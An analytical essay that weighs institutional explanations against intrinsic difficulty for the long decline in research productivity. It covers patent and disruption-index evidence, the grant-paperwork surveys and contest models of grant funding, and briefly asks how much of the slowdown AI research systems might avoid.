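# Institutional explanations for slowing science, and how much of the slowdown AI researchers could avoid

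## The measured slowdown and the two kinds of explanation for it

Research productivity is the amount of progress each researcher produces. Economists calculate it by dividing the growth rate of something people value, such as output per worker, crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, by the effective number of researchers working to raise it. By several such measures, it has fallen for decades. Governments and companies pay for far more research than they did in the mid-twentieth century, but growth has not sped up to match.

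There are two broad explanations for the slowdown. One is that ideas have become harder to find, because researchers made the easy discoveries first and later researchers get less for the same work. Intrinsic difficulty is the part of the increase in work per discovery that would remain even under ideal institutions. The other, the institutional explanation, is that rules, funding, incentives and organisation lower output however hard the ideas are to find. For example, scientists write grant applications when they could be running experiments, and cautious reviewers turn down bold proposals.

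Both explanations can be true at once, and most people in the argument accept some of each but disagree about the proportions. The proportions now matter for a new reason: the arrival of AI researchers, meaning AI systems that carry out research tasks from question to result with little human direction. These systems don't need tenure, for example, so they might avoid much of the trouble if it is mostly institutional, but they would face the same difficulty as people if the remaining ideas are simply hard.

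### Growth as a product of two numbers

The standard measurement comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Suppose 1,000 researchers keep crop yields growing at 2 percent a year, and forty years later the same growth takes 4,000. Research productivity has then fallen by three quarters. Economists rarely have a headcount they trust, so they divide research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. The result is the number of "effective" researchers, meaning the skilled workers the money could have hired.

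Computer chips are the best-known case. Sustaining Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing at roughly the same rate, so each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026), a study of how science might decay as a social system, gives the same result as a loss of about 5 percent a year. At that rate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, and a 41-fold fall takes between five and six halvings.

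The identity is true by definition, because research productivity is whatever number makes the multiplication come out, so it can't be used to identify a cause. For that, economists add a model. In the usual one, research productivity equals δ × A^(−β), where A is the stock of ideas already found. The exponent β measures how much harder the next proportional gain becomes as the stock grows. The multiplier δ covers everything else that affects how well researchers turn effort into ideas, including any effect of grant rules or paperwork.

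Bloom and colleagues hold δ constant and attribute the whole decline to β. Someone who thinks institutions got steadily worse could use the same numbers, hold β at zero, and attribute the whole decline to δ. Both attributions are assumptions, so the 41-fold figure is strong evidence that something has slowed but much weaker evidence about the cause.

### Growth or ideas?

The numerator in these measures is growth, which also depends on what happens between an idea and a sale. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether research still produces ideas at the old rate and whether ideas still produce growth.

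They had better data than their predecessors, having used confidential Census Bureau records to build a panel of US private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021 and matched it to patents. As in earlier studies, research inputs grew, roughly tripling, while growth in sales per worker stayed flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their starting level. Among publicly traded firms, the group that many earlier economists studied, the same ratio ended lower than it began. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than 70 percent in the 1970s to about 30 percent by the 2010s, as patenting shifted to software, professional services and management firms, many of which never list on a stock exchange.

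Fort and colleagues also looked within firms. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent went on to get about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s the figure was a little under 5 percent. They don't present these as causal estimates, since a firm having a good decade may both spend more and invent more. But this would explain the trend only if the good decades kept getting better, which would be odd if ideas are running out.

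The second half of the path, from patents to growth, held up as well. In the first period, a patent stock that grew 10 percentage points faster went with 1.2 points of extra growth in sales per worker, and in the last period with 3.7 points. But the growth that firms had in common, after Fort and colleagues accounted for patents, size and age, rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily. They suspect that ideas now spread less from one firm to another, perhaps because very large companies have become better at keeping rivals out. They also note that US firms increasingly design at home and manufacture abroad, where the researchers' data don't capture the sales.

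If that is right, part of the slowdown happens after invention. Neither explanation would account for that part, since it would not be caused by harder ideas or by timid grant reviewers.

A patent records an invention that somebody thought worth protecting, with a date and an owner, and economists can count patents over decades. But patent data miss whatever firms keep as trade secrets and most of basic science, where complaints about institutions are loudest. Patents also vary widely in value, and some firms file them mainly to obstruct competitors. To account for quality, Fort and colleagues check their result using citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from what came before and resembles what came after. Both measures also end higher per research dollar than they started, although breakthroughs rose sharply with the personal computer and the internet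 and then fell sharply. Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas might be the ones that drive growth, and might be getting scarcer.

Another problem with the title is that a patent count measures the number of ideas, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure proportional growth. If the stock of ideas triples and each research dollar yields 1.5 times as many new ideas as before, each dollar adds half as large a proportion to the stock. In the model above, any β between zero and one produces this combination of more ideas per researcher and less growth per researcher. Fort and colleagues do find that the national patent stock grew faster over the period, with large cycles. But research input tripled, so the stock's growth rate would also have had to triple to keep growth per dollar steady. The two sets of numbers can therefore both be right, and the newer set rules out a crude version of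 "ideas are running out" without ruling out intrinsic difficulty.

### The disruption index

Patents don't cover most basic science, so other researchers used citations. The disruption index scores a paper from −1, if later papers all cite it together with its predecessors, to +1, if they all cite it instead of its predecessors.

Suppose a paper cites two older papers, and over the next five years ten papers cite it, its references, or both. Six cite only the new paper, two cite it along with at least one of the older ones, and two cite only the older ones. The score is the first group minus the second, divided by the total, which gives (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. The idea is that a paper has sent the field in a new direction if it makes its predecessors unnecessary. If the first six papers had also cited the older work, the score would have been (0 − 8) / 10, or −0.8, and the paper would count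 as "consolidating".

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62. Kohn and Sham's paper, the basis of a standard method for calculating how electrons behave in materials, scored −0.22, so a low score is not necessarily a mark of failure. The average score for papers fell by around 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, and the average for patents fell by around 80 percent between 1980 and 2010. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, more than 300 news outlets covered the result, and it was mentioned in congressional hearings and White House speeches.

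*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the formula gives a perfect score of 1 to any paper with no references and at least one citation, because later papers can't cite references that don't exist. A cited paper therefore looks maximally disruptive if the database has lost its reference list. The 2023 data contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had dropped them from the published histograms, though they stayed in the averages. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents with perfect scores and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. As record-keeping improved over the decades, these false scores became less common and the average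 fell. Without them, the decline for papers almost disappears and the decline for patents shrinks.

*Nature* published this critique on August 12, 2026, almost three years after it was submitted. In its milder new title, artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, told his university, VUB in Brussels, that the correction doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking either.

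The original team replied in the same issue. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) dispute the critics' data in a longer version of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. Holst and colleagues had relied heavily on a free database with about three times as many entries with no recorded references as the commercial one behind the 2023 study. About a fifth of the entries that Park's team could check were not research. They included obituaries, editorials, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* series. Of the 100 papers that the critics had checked by hand, 48 also appeared in the commercial database, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. Park and colleagues then applied the critics' statistical correction to the original data and still found a clear decline in disruptiveness of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010.

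The reply is convincing on the quality of the critics' sample, but the critics have the stronger case on the size of the decline. In the 2023 study, the average for the social sciences fell from 0.52 to 0.04, and a drop of 0.082 is about a sixth of that. The comparison is rough because the two calculations differ in other ways, but a 90 percent collapse is no longer safe to quote. Park and colleagues point out that 0.082 is nearly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. That makes the decline sound large, but it could equally mean that the index, which runs from −1 to +1, barely distinguishes Nobel-winning work from average work.

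Other critics had questioned the measured decline on different grounds. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that as the number of papers available to cite grows, later papers become more likely to cite both a work and its predecessors, which lowers scores whatever the science is like. The Economist reports that Alexander Petersen and colleagues, who raised this problem, found in a reanalysis that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980, especially in information technology.

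On the other side, most of the many studies listed in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) find a decline, including one of 463,000 physics papers in which it starts around the 1960s. Many of these studies use the same index and overlapping databases, so a hundred of them are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent tests. Studies that analyse text and use no citations are stronger evidence. Park and colleagues' observation that a few young fields, including AI and fetal surgery, have become more disruptive also counts for more, because a purely mechanical artefact wouldn't produce that pattern.

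*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) makes the most radical objection, that nobody should infer breakthroughs from citation patterns at all. Even if the decline is real, the index can't show its cause, because cautious funders would produce the same decline as fields with fewer surprises left.

### Less left to find, or worse ways of looking

Sobkowicz compares the candidate causes. One view is that the big things are mostly known and the growing effort goes into filling gaps. Similar claims have been wrong before, since eminent physicists announced that physics was nearly complete shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics. A more careful version, called the burden of knowledge, holds that plenty remains to be discovered, but that each generation must learn more before it can contribute because knowledge accumulates.

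The other kind of explanation is selection. Funders and journals reject unfamiliar work, so researchers who notice this propose safer work. Sobkowicz, who has built simulations of grant review, thinks this selection strengthens the drift toward incremental papers beyond what the growth of science would cause by itself.

Some mechanisms are partly intrinsic and partly institutional. In very large fields, it is hard for new papers to get attention, and citations keep going to the same established works. Any field that grows will get crowded, but part of the crowding comes from promotion committees that count papers, a practice they could change. How a cause is classified therefore depends partly on which practices one can imagine changing.

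### The White House's case against the institutions

The fullest official statement of the institutional explanation is *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios 2026), a report to the president from the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It concerns the American system, in which a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a funded project and is responsible for it, sends a proposal to a funding agency. A grant panel of experts then scores the proposal against the competition. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, the standard award is the R01. It typically pays about $250,000 a year for a project specified in advance, and researchers often treat their first R01 as the mark of independence.

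Kratsios thinks this system no longer works. Panels decide by consensus, which discourages transformative ideas. Grants are short and tied to projects, so investigators choose work that is sure to produce some result. The federal government added at least 270 new requirements to research grants between 1991 and January 2025, some awards take up to 20 months to arrive, and investigators spend nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork. The average age of new principal investigators at NIH rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2008. Kratsios also says that diversity criteria in grant review weaken selection on merit. He attributes all of these problems to a lack of accountability, since an agency faces no consequences for rejecting a breakthrough or for funding safe work that changes nothing.

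He cites the chip figures from Bloom and colleagues as evidence of the slowdown. He also cites farming, where research effort has grown by a factor of 3 to 25 since 1969 while yield growth has stayed mostly flat, and Eroom's law, the long fall in new drugs per billion dollars of research spending.

Kratsios concedes that "slowdown in mature scientific subfields may be inevitable," but he then argues against this for several paragraphs. He cites one of Max Planck's professors, who told Planck that physics was nearly finished, and a nineteenth-century medical writer who thought surgery was running out of new fields to conquer. In Kratsios's view, fields have only ever seemed exhausted because people lacked the tools to make the next discoveries.

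These examples are not enough to prove his argument. The Planck story shows that experts are bad at judging when a field is finished, but a discovery revived physics without any reform of funding. Medicine is better evidence for him, because new medical schools and research hospitals did come before its revival. But people retell the stories of fields that revived and forget the ones that didn't. Intrinsic difficulty can also be the correct explanation for fifty years of slow progress, until somebody invents the right instrument.

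To address these causes, he proposes fast grants, long grants that fund people rather than projects, independent research teams outside universities, and "golden tickets" that let a single reviewer rescue a proposal the others dislike. He also wants agencies to run controlled experiments on their own methods, which is sensible because he doesn't yet know which of these causes matters most. He extends the argument to AI, warning that institutions built for the last century will slow down even the most capable models.

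Kratsios treats the fall in the disruptiveness of papers and patents as an established fact in his letter to the president, dated July 21, 2026. The critique of that evidence in *Nature* came out three weeks later. Part of his case concerns what happens after invention, the stage where Fort and colleagues say growth has weakened. He argues that decades of offshoring let rivals abroad capture the returns on American discoveries, and he wants to bring advanced manufacturing back. Changes to grant review would not recover those returns.

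One can also accept the whole diagnosis and still object that the administration is making the problem worse. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave senior political appointees a part in reviewing discretionary grants. His budget request for fiscal 2026 asked Congress to cut NIH by about 40 percent and the National Science Foundation, the main funder of basic research outside medicine, by more than half. Congress sets the budget and does not have to agree. But when agencies have less money to award, more proposals fail, scientists write more proposals for each award, and review panels can take fewer risks. Kratsios himself complains about these problems. His defence is that elected officials should set priorities for public money while scientists remain free to design the research. That may be right, but researchers who already tone down proposals to please a panel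 now have to please an appointee as well, and the appointee faces no greater penalty than the panel did for rejecting a breakthrough.

The hardest problem for the institutional explanation is the size and persistence of the decline. If the paperwork figure is right and a reform gave every investigator back the lost half of the working week, output would double once. The time lost to paperwork is a one-off loss, meaning that an obstacle takes away a fixed proportion of output. Removing the obstacle raises output but does not stop a continuing decline. A doubling would be very large by the standards of science policy, but it would reverse only one of the more than five halvings in a 41-fold fall. If research productivity kept halving every 13 years, the gain would be gone in 13 years. To explain the whole trend, institutions would have had to get about 5 percent worse every year since the 1930s.

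## How to test whether institutions caused a slowdown

An obstacle can waste a lot of research effort without contributing to the decline in research productivity. Suppose grant applications had taken up a third of every scientist's time since 1935. Abolishing them would be a good idea, but they couldn't explain why productivity is lower now than in 1935, because they would have reduced output by the same proportion in both periods.

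Anyone who blames a particular obstacle for the slowdown therefore has to answer four questions:

1. Timing: did the obstacle grow while research productivity fell?
2. Size: is it large enough to account for much of the fall?
3. Removal: does output rise when somebody removes it?
4. Direction: does it cause low productivity, or is it a response to harder problems?

The timing test is better at ruling causes out than at confirming them, because many things have grown since the 1930s and any of them will line up with a long decline in productivity. The case against a particular obstacle is stronger if productivity fell furthest in the fields or countries where that obstacle grew most.

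The removal test is hard to run cleanly because reformers rarely change one thing at a time. A funder that drops its progress reports may also choose better scientists and pay them more. A fair test needs a comparison group of similar scientists who kept the old rules, ideally assigned by lottery. It also needs a sensible measure of output, since doubling the number of papers does not necessarily double progress.

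The easiest test to forget is whether an institutional change caused the slowdown or was a response to harder problems. For example, coordinating a large research team takes time, but teams may have grown because modern problems need more kinds of expertise than one person can learn. In that case, breaking the teams up would lower output. The best evidence comes from cases where an obstacle changed for reasons unrelated to the science, such as a new law or a budget dispute, because the problems don't become harder at the same time.

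### From lost output to years

The size test needs some arithmetic. Let k be the factor by which output would rise if the obstacle disappeared. If an obstacle wastes half of all output, k is 2. If it wastes a fifth, k is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. Then:

years gained = 13 × log2(k)

share of the fall since the 1930s = ln(k) / ln(41)

The first formula gives the number of doublings in k, each of which offsets 13 years of decline, multiplied by 13. The second is the logarithm of k as a share of the logarithm of the whole 41-fold fall. For k = 2, the gain is 13 years, and the share is 0.69 / 3.71, or about 19 percent.

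| Output the obstacle wastes | k | Years gained | Share of the 41-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 4 | 6% |
| 33% | 1.5 | 8 | 11% |
| 50% | 2 | 13 | 19% |
| 75% | 4 | 26 | 37% |
| 90% | 10 | 43 | 62% |
| 98% | 41 | 70 | 100% |

The second formula uses logarithms because separate losses multiply. If paperwork takes half of a scientist's hours, and cautious panels halve the value of the work done in the remaining hours, output is a quarter of what it could be. Adding the two 50 percent losses would wrongly give an output of zero. Multiplying the two factors of 2 gives k = 4, and taking logarithms turns the factors into shares that can be added, a little under 19 percent each and 37 percent together.

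Multiplying the factors works only if the losses are separate. Suppose one survey finds that paperwork of all kinds takes 40 percent of scientists' time, and another finds that grant applications take 20 percent. The applications are part of the paperwork, so the correct factor is 1.67, which gives between nine and ten years. Multiplying by another 1.25 for the applications would count them twice and give almost 14 years. Some overlaps are harder to see. If low success rates make scientists both write more applications and propose safer work, an experiment that raises success rates will reduce both losses. Its result will already include the benefit of bolder proposals, which shouldn't be added again.

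Some causes raise research productivity. If computers and better instruments have doubled what a researcher can do since the 1930s, everything else must have lowered productivity 82-fold to produce the measured fall. The shares of the fall attributed to harmful causes can then add up to more than 100 percent.

Both formulas rest on assumptions that favor the institutional explanation. The share is correct only if the obstacle did not exist in the 1930s. If it wasted a tenth of output then and wastes half now, only the increase in waste counts, so the factor is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and the share drops to 16 percent. The number of years gained is correct only if productivity keeps falling at its old pace after the reform. In the standard model, each discovery makes the next one harder, so faster discovery uses up the easier ideas sooner and the gain in productivity wears off in fewer than 13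 years, though society would still keep the extra discoveries.

### Companies without grant panels

Most complaints about research institutions concern universities and the agencies that fund them, but companies do most American research. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the federal office that tracks this spending, estimates in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* that the country spent $792 billion on research and development in 2024, in 2017 dollars. Business paid for about three quarters of it. Federally funded research at universities, where grant panels mainly operate, came to about $46 billion, or 6 percent of the total.

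The dollar figure probably understates the importance of universities, because two thirds of the total went on experimental development, which is mostly turning existing knowledge into products. Even so, if grant panels and tenure were the main problem, companies should have escaped most of the decline, and chip companies didn't. Their 18-fold fall in research productivity works out at about 7 percent a year, according to Asterisk, a magazine that reviewed the evidence. That is faster than the 5 percent a year for the economy as a whole, even though managers choose the projects at chip companies and engineers don't wait for tenure.

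The comparison is strong evidence against academic institutions as the main cause. It is much weaker evidence against institutions in general, because companies have their own bureaucracies, and corporate budget committees can be as risk-averse as grant panels.

Defenders of the institutional explanation reply that industry draws on academic science. If universities make fewer useful discoveries, companies have less to build on, and their research productivity falls however well they manage their own laboratories. This is plausible, and economists can test it by studying cases where academic science changed for reasons unrelated to industry. If the defenders are right, research productivity should change most at the companies that depend most on academic science.

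Companies do respond to public spending on science. *From Public Labs to Private Firms* (Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues, 2025) compared companies after France spent several billion euros on clusters of academic laboratories. The quarter of companies whose work was closest to the funded science increased their research effort by 20 percent relative to the quarter whose work was furthest from it. This is good evidence of a link, but research effort is an input, not an output. If the closest companies' output rose by less than 20 percent, their research productivity fell.

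Dyèvre (2025), in *Public vs. private R&D*, estimates that the reduced role of public research explains about a third of the decline in US productivity growth since 1960. Dyèvre used swings in agency budgets, such as the surge at NASA after Sputnik, to estimate how much companies gain from public research in related technologies, then built a model of the economy from the results. Government-funded research as a share of the US economy peaked in 1964 and has since fallen by two thirds. Publicly funded patents cite scientific papers nearly four times as often as private patents do, and they are 19 percent more likely to be breakthroughs.

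A third of the decline in growth is a much smaller part of the decline in research productivity. Suppose growth had halved, from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. Restoring a third of the loss would raise it to 1.33 percent. Even if this took no additional researchers, k would be 1.33, which is about 8 percent of the 41-fold fall. Most of that fall comes from the increase in the number of researchers.

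Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, studied listed US companies between 1980 and 2015. To isolate the effect of public science, they used the changes in agency research budgets predicted by the political make-up of congressional subcommittees, which has little to do with the state of technology. A company's own research barely changed when universities published more papers in its fields. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of relevant PhD dissertations raised a company's patents by about 53 percent. The same increase in relevant university patents lowered them by about 51 percent, perhaps because startups used those inventions to compete with established firms.

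The life sciences were a partial exception, because published research there encouraged some corporate innovation. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that each extra $10 million of NIH funding in a research area leads to 2.3 more private patents.

If these results are right, problems in universities affect most large companies through the people universities train. But American universities more than doubled their output of science PhDs between 1981 and 2016 while research productivity kept falling, so a shortage of trained people fails the timing test. The training itself may have got worse, for example because cautious panels steer supervisors, and so their students, towards less useful problems, but that would need separate evidence.

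All these studies examine changes in the amount of public research. To support the institutional explanation, economists would need to examine changes in how funders run it. They might find, for instance, that after one funder made its panels more cautious, companies that hire the scientists it funds began to get less from their own research than similar companies did. The drug industry would be the best place to look because it makes the most direct use of academic science.

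### The reformers' hidden factor

*Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, argues that falling returns in chips are weak evidence that ideas in general are running out. Any single line of work yields fewer new ideas over time, and people move to another. Progressive rock is less inventive than it was in the 1970s, but musicians have since invented other genres. Chip density might be a similar case, with plenty of progress still available from better software or completely different kinds of computer.

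The essay suggests that a hidden factor may have made research many times less productive, and that later generations will find it obvious. It offers several candidates. The great corporate laboratories declined while American universities grew from 80,000 teaching staff in the 1930s to more than 1.5 million. Academics compete for citations, which reward work that other academics respect, whether or not it is useful or true. Scientists competing for a fixed pot of grants have an incentive to put more work into applications until that work is worth nearly as much as the grants. High rents keep people out of the cities where most innovation happens. Beyond institutions, there may be fewer geniuses doing research, and lead pollution may have damaged the brains of several generations.

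Works in Progress argues only that such causes could be large enough to make the slowdown avoidable, and doesn't commit to any of them. That is a fair warning against fatalism. But none of the four tests can rule out a factor that nobody has identified, and some of the named factors do badly on them. Average blood lead in the 1990s was about half its 1970s peak, yet research productivity has shown no sign of recovery. Childhood damage lasts, so a recovery might come late, but it should appear first among younger researchers. The essay also calls academic research the largest part of the research pipeline, but it is far from the largest when measured by spending.

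The music analogy is better, but it has a limit, because figures for the whole economy include all the new genres and still show a large fall in research productivity. Those figures have the opposite flaw, since an economy that makes more kinds of product needs more researchers in total, even if research on each product is as productive as ever. Data on individual companies are a useful compromise, because a company can drop a stale product and work on a new one.

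Boeing and Hünermund (2020) make this point in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, then apply the company-level method of Bloom and colleagues to two countries with very different institutions. In Germany, research productivity fell by an average of 5.2 percent a year between the 1990s and the 2010s, halving about every 13 years, as in the United States. The average covers four measures of output, with declines ranging from 2.4 percent a year for sales per worker to 7.8 percent for total sales.

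Germany is a better comparison than China. Research productivity in China fell by about 24 percent a year between 2001 and 2019, but Chinese companies were also increasing their effective number of researchers by more than 20 percent a year. Few research systems could absorb that many newcomers without a drop in output per person. By the 2010s, the decline in China had slowed to 7.3 percent a year.

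The German result is a serious problem for any explanation specific to the United States. NIH panels and federal grant requirements did not slow down German manufacturers, at least not directly. If ideas are getting harder to find, that would slow down companies everywhere, because nature is the same in every country.

It isn't decisive, though. Of the nearly 65,000 German companies in the survey, only 230 to 1,317 had enough data for each estimate, and Boeing and Hünermund left out any decade in which a company shrank. Companies also tend to grow more slowly as they age, so following the same ones from one decade to the next would tend to show a decline in any country. Weaker competition could have the same effect. Asterisk describes research by Ryan Decker and colleagues in which less productive American firms took market share from more productive ones. If that happened in Germany too,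 sales per researcher would fall even if the researchers were just as inventive as before.

The two countries also share some institutions. German and American academics compete to publish in many of the same journals, and companies in both countries can read the same papers. Boeing and Hünermund think that institutions matter, and they warn that China's inward-looking, state-directed innovation policy could make its research productivity fall faster than elsewhere. But an institutional cause of the main trend would have to affect both German manufacturers and American chip companies. Publication pressure might do so if it damages the science that both rely on, and so might the general growth of large organisations, but the NIH grant panel is much less likely to.

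## Research time lost to grant applications and paperwork

The claim that American scientists spend nearly half their time on paperwork goes back to three surveys by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and universities that tries to reduce the administrative work that comes with research grants. Kratsios carefully limits the claim to federally funded research time, but people who repeat it often drop that limit. They also tend to call the whole total paperwork, though it includes much that isn't paperwork.

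### What the surveys counted

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Federally funded research time not spent on active research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 23,325 | 6,081 (26%) | 42% |
| 2012 | 53,428 | 14,040 (26%) | 42% |
| 2018 | 56,869 | 11,167 (20%) | 44% |

*2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account. It analysed 13,453 replies from principal investigators with active federal projects at 111 universities and research institutes, after removing postdocs and part-time staff. Each investigator divided the time they spent on federally funded research into five categories. Active research, which included reading, running experiments, analysing data and writing papers, took 57.7 percent. Writing proposals took 15.4 percent, progress reports 7.6 percent, and getting approvals and drafting protocols before a grant began 5.7 percent. The remaining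 13.6 percent went to running the project once the money arrived, including buying supplies, watching the budget, managing staff and complying with regulations.

Some of that work would exist without any government. Company and university laboratories alike need someone to order reagents and decide whether to keep a technician on. These tasks take time away from experiments, but no reform of federal rules would recover all of that time.

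The investigators were also estimating from memory, and about three quarters of those invited didn't answer. People who resent administration have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, but the busiest may not have had half an hour to spare. Everyone in the sample held a federal grant, so the surveys leave out scientists who spent months on applications and won nothing.

The 2005 and 2012 surveys may also have measured different work. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell 2009) reports that the 42 percent in 2005 left out writing new applications and competitive renewals, because investigators can't charge that work to an existing grant. Schneider and colleagues counted it in 2012. If the 2005 respondents really did leave it out, the matching totals are a coincidence. Without proposals, the other tasks in 2012 took about 32 percent of the remaining time, so the burden of those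 other tasks would have fallen by a quarter in seven years while the rules multiplied, which is hard to believe. More likely, many respondents in 2005 counted their applications anyway, since the category "pre-award activities" included preparing budgets. Either way, the surveys are better evidence that the burden was large than that it was stable.

By 2018 the share had risen to 44.3 percent, with the largest increase in writing reports, according to the University of Miami's *FDP Meeting* (2018), a set of notes by the university's faculty representative. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) describes the two-point rise as statistically significant and puts the burden at about 12 hours a week. However, a significance test accounts only for random sampling error. The response rate also dropped from 26 to 20 percent, and a change in who answers could easily move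 the average by two points.

### Half of which hours?

Professors do many things besides federally funded research. In the 2012 survey they spent 49.8 percent of their working time on research of any kind, and 73 percent of that on federal projects. The share of all working time that went on the requirements of federal research was therefore:

0.498 × 0.73 × 0.42 = 0.15

That is between seven and eight hours in a 50-hour week. Masucci's figure for 2018 is higher, at 12 hours, or about a quarter of a 50-hour week, and would mean that investigators spent about 27 hours a week on federal projects. People who say that scientists spend half their working lives on paperwork are mistaking a share of the time spent on federal projects for a share of all working time.

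For *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) emailed about 131,000 professors at the 158 American universities with the largest research budgets, and 4,357 completed the questionnaire. Respondents expected to work 49 hours a week on average, with 37 percent of that time going to research, 9 percent to fundraising, 27 percent to teaching, 16 percent to administration, and the rest to clinical and other work.

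The response rate was very low, at 3.3 percent. To check who had replied, Myers and colleagues matched names to publication and grant records. Respondents' output and funding were within a few percent of the average for everyone they could match, though medical schools were under-represented.

The 9 percent and 42 percent figures can both be right because they measure different things. Myers and colleagues included historians and lawyers, many of whom never apply for a federal grant, and asked about all working hours over the next five years. Their fundraising category covered only time spent raising money. Time spent on purchasing or safety forms would have gone under research or administration, depending on how each professor classified it.

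The two surveys give reasonably close figures for the time spent on applications, considering how differently the two groups of researchers worked. In the 2012 survey, proposals took 15.4 percent of the time spent on federal research. In the later one, fundraising took 9 of the 46 percentage points spent on research and fundraising together, or 20 percent. Applications seem to take between a sixth and a fifth of American professors' research time, and perhaps a quarter for those who do any fundraising.

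### More rules, and the case for keeping some

The number of federal requirements has grown much faster than the surveys' estimate of the time they take. According to the National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), 62 percent of the federal research rules adopted or substantially changed since 1991 date from 2014 to 2024. That is more than three times the earlier yearly pace. *Reducing Administrative Burden in Federal Research Grants to Universities* (Mosley, Forsberg and Ngo, 2020) counts 110 new requirements between 1991 and 2018, and Kratsios counts at least 270 up to January 2025. If those two counts use similar methods, more than half of the growth came after the last survey, and the true burden may now be well above 44 percent.

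The number of rules may not be a good measure of the burden, because a new box on a form counts the same as a national security regime. Rules for research security, which cover foreign ties, travel and cybersecurity, have expanded since 2021. Universities that receive more than $100 million a year in federal research money estimated that complying with the disclosure part costs them about $444,000 a year each. They expected an NIH policy on managing and sharing data to cost nearly $1.4 million a year. Together, that is under 2 percent of federal research money even for a university just above the $100 million threshold. This is a lot for two policies, but small compared with the yearly fall in research productivity.

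Universities create part of the burden themselves. They fear penalties and bad publicity, so they often interpret a rule as strictly as possible and then add rules of their own. Mosley and colleagues, who all worked in university administration, looked at 35 audits by the inspector general of the National Science Foundation. The auditors questioned under $30 million out of $6 billion in spending, and the agency eventually disallowed $3.1 million, about 0.05% of the total. The average dispute took more than a year to settle, and by then the press had reported the larger figure. Staff at one university spent about 3,000 hours answering its auditors. After an audit like that, a university might well keep its strict internal procedures even if Congress repealed the rule behind them.

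The National Academies committee complains that agencies apply equally strict rules to high-risk and low-risk research, and that their requirements overlap or even conflict. For example, two federal offices regulate experiments on animals, and a laboratory can fall under both. The committee doesn't want to abolish oversight, though. Taxpayers are entitled to know how their money was spent, and rules protect patients in trials, laboratory animals and people who live near dangerous experiments. Some rules also make the results more reliable.

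Some paperwork prevents other losses, so the hours spent on it are not all a net loss. If a financial check takes a thousand hours and stops a fraud that would have wasted two thousand, scrapping it lowers output. Nobody has good figures for how often that happens. Mosley and colleagues point out that officials mostly judge a research regulation by whether universities comply with it, not by whether it improved anything.

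Paperwork does fairly well on the test of direction. Most of these rules came from Congress, presidents and auditors, and ideas getting harder to find can't explain, for example, why a university has to file a form about foreign travel. Data policies and safety rules are partial exceptions, since some of them were introduced because research now uses new kinds of data and techniques.

### Grants as a contest

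Time lost to applications differs from time lost to compliance because scientists impose much of the application work on one another. Spending an extra week polishing a proposal improves one applicant's chances by lowering everyone else's. If all the applicants do this, they each lose a week and the funder awards the same number of grants as before.

Economists model this as a contest. In the simplest version, n equally good scientists compete for one grant worth V to the winner, and each one's chance of winning is their own effort divided by everybody's effort. They all keep adding effort until another hour costs as much as it brings in. This gives:

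effort per applicant = V × (n − 1) / n²

combined effort = V × (n − 1) / n = V × (1 − success rate)

Suppose the grant is worth 200 days of work. With two applicants, each spends 50 days applying, for a total of 100. With five, each spends 32 days, for a total of 160. With ten, each spends only 18 days because the odds are so poor, but the total rises to 180. As the success rate falls, the applicants' combined effort approaches the full value of the grant, which is the outcome Works in Progress warned about.

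Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom (2019) built a more realistic model in *Contest Models Highlight Inherent Inefficiencies of Scientific Funding Competitions*. Their scientists have ideas of different value, and the funder ranks the proposals and pays for the best. They found that when a funder can support only a few proposals, the effort spent writing all of them may be comparable to the scientific value of the funded research. Scientists also want grants for promotion or prestige, which can push the effort above that value.

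*Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2024) reports that success rates in 2020 ranged from 11 percent at the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, to 33 percent at the German Research Foundation, with NIH at 21 percent. In the simple model, applicants would together spend 89 percent of a grant's value at the Wellcome Trust and 67 percent at the German Research Foundation.

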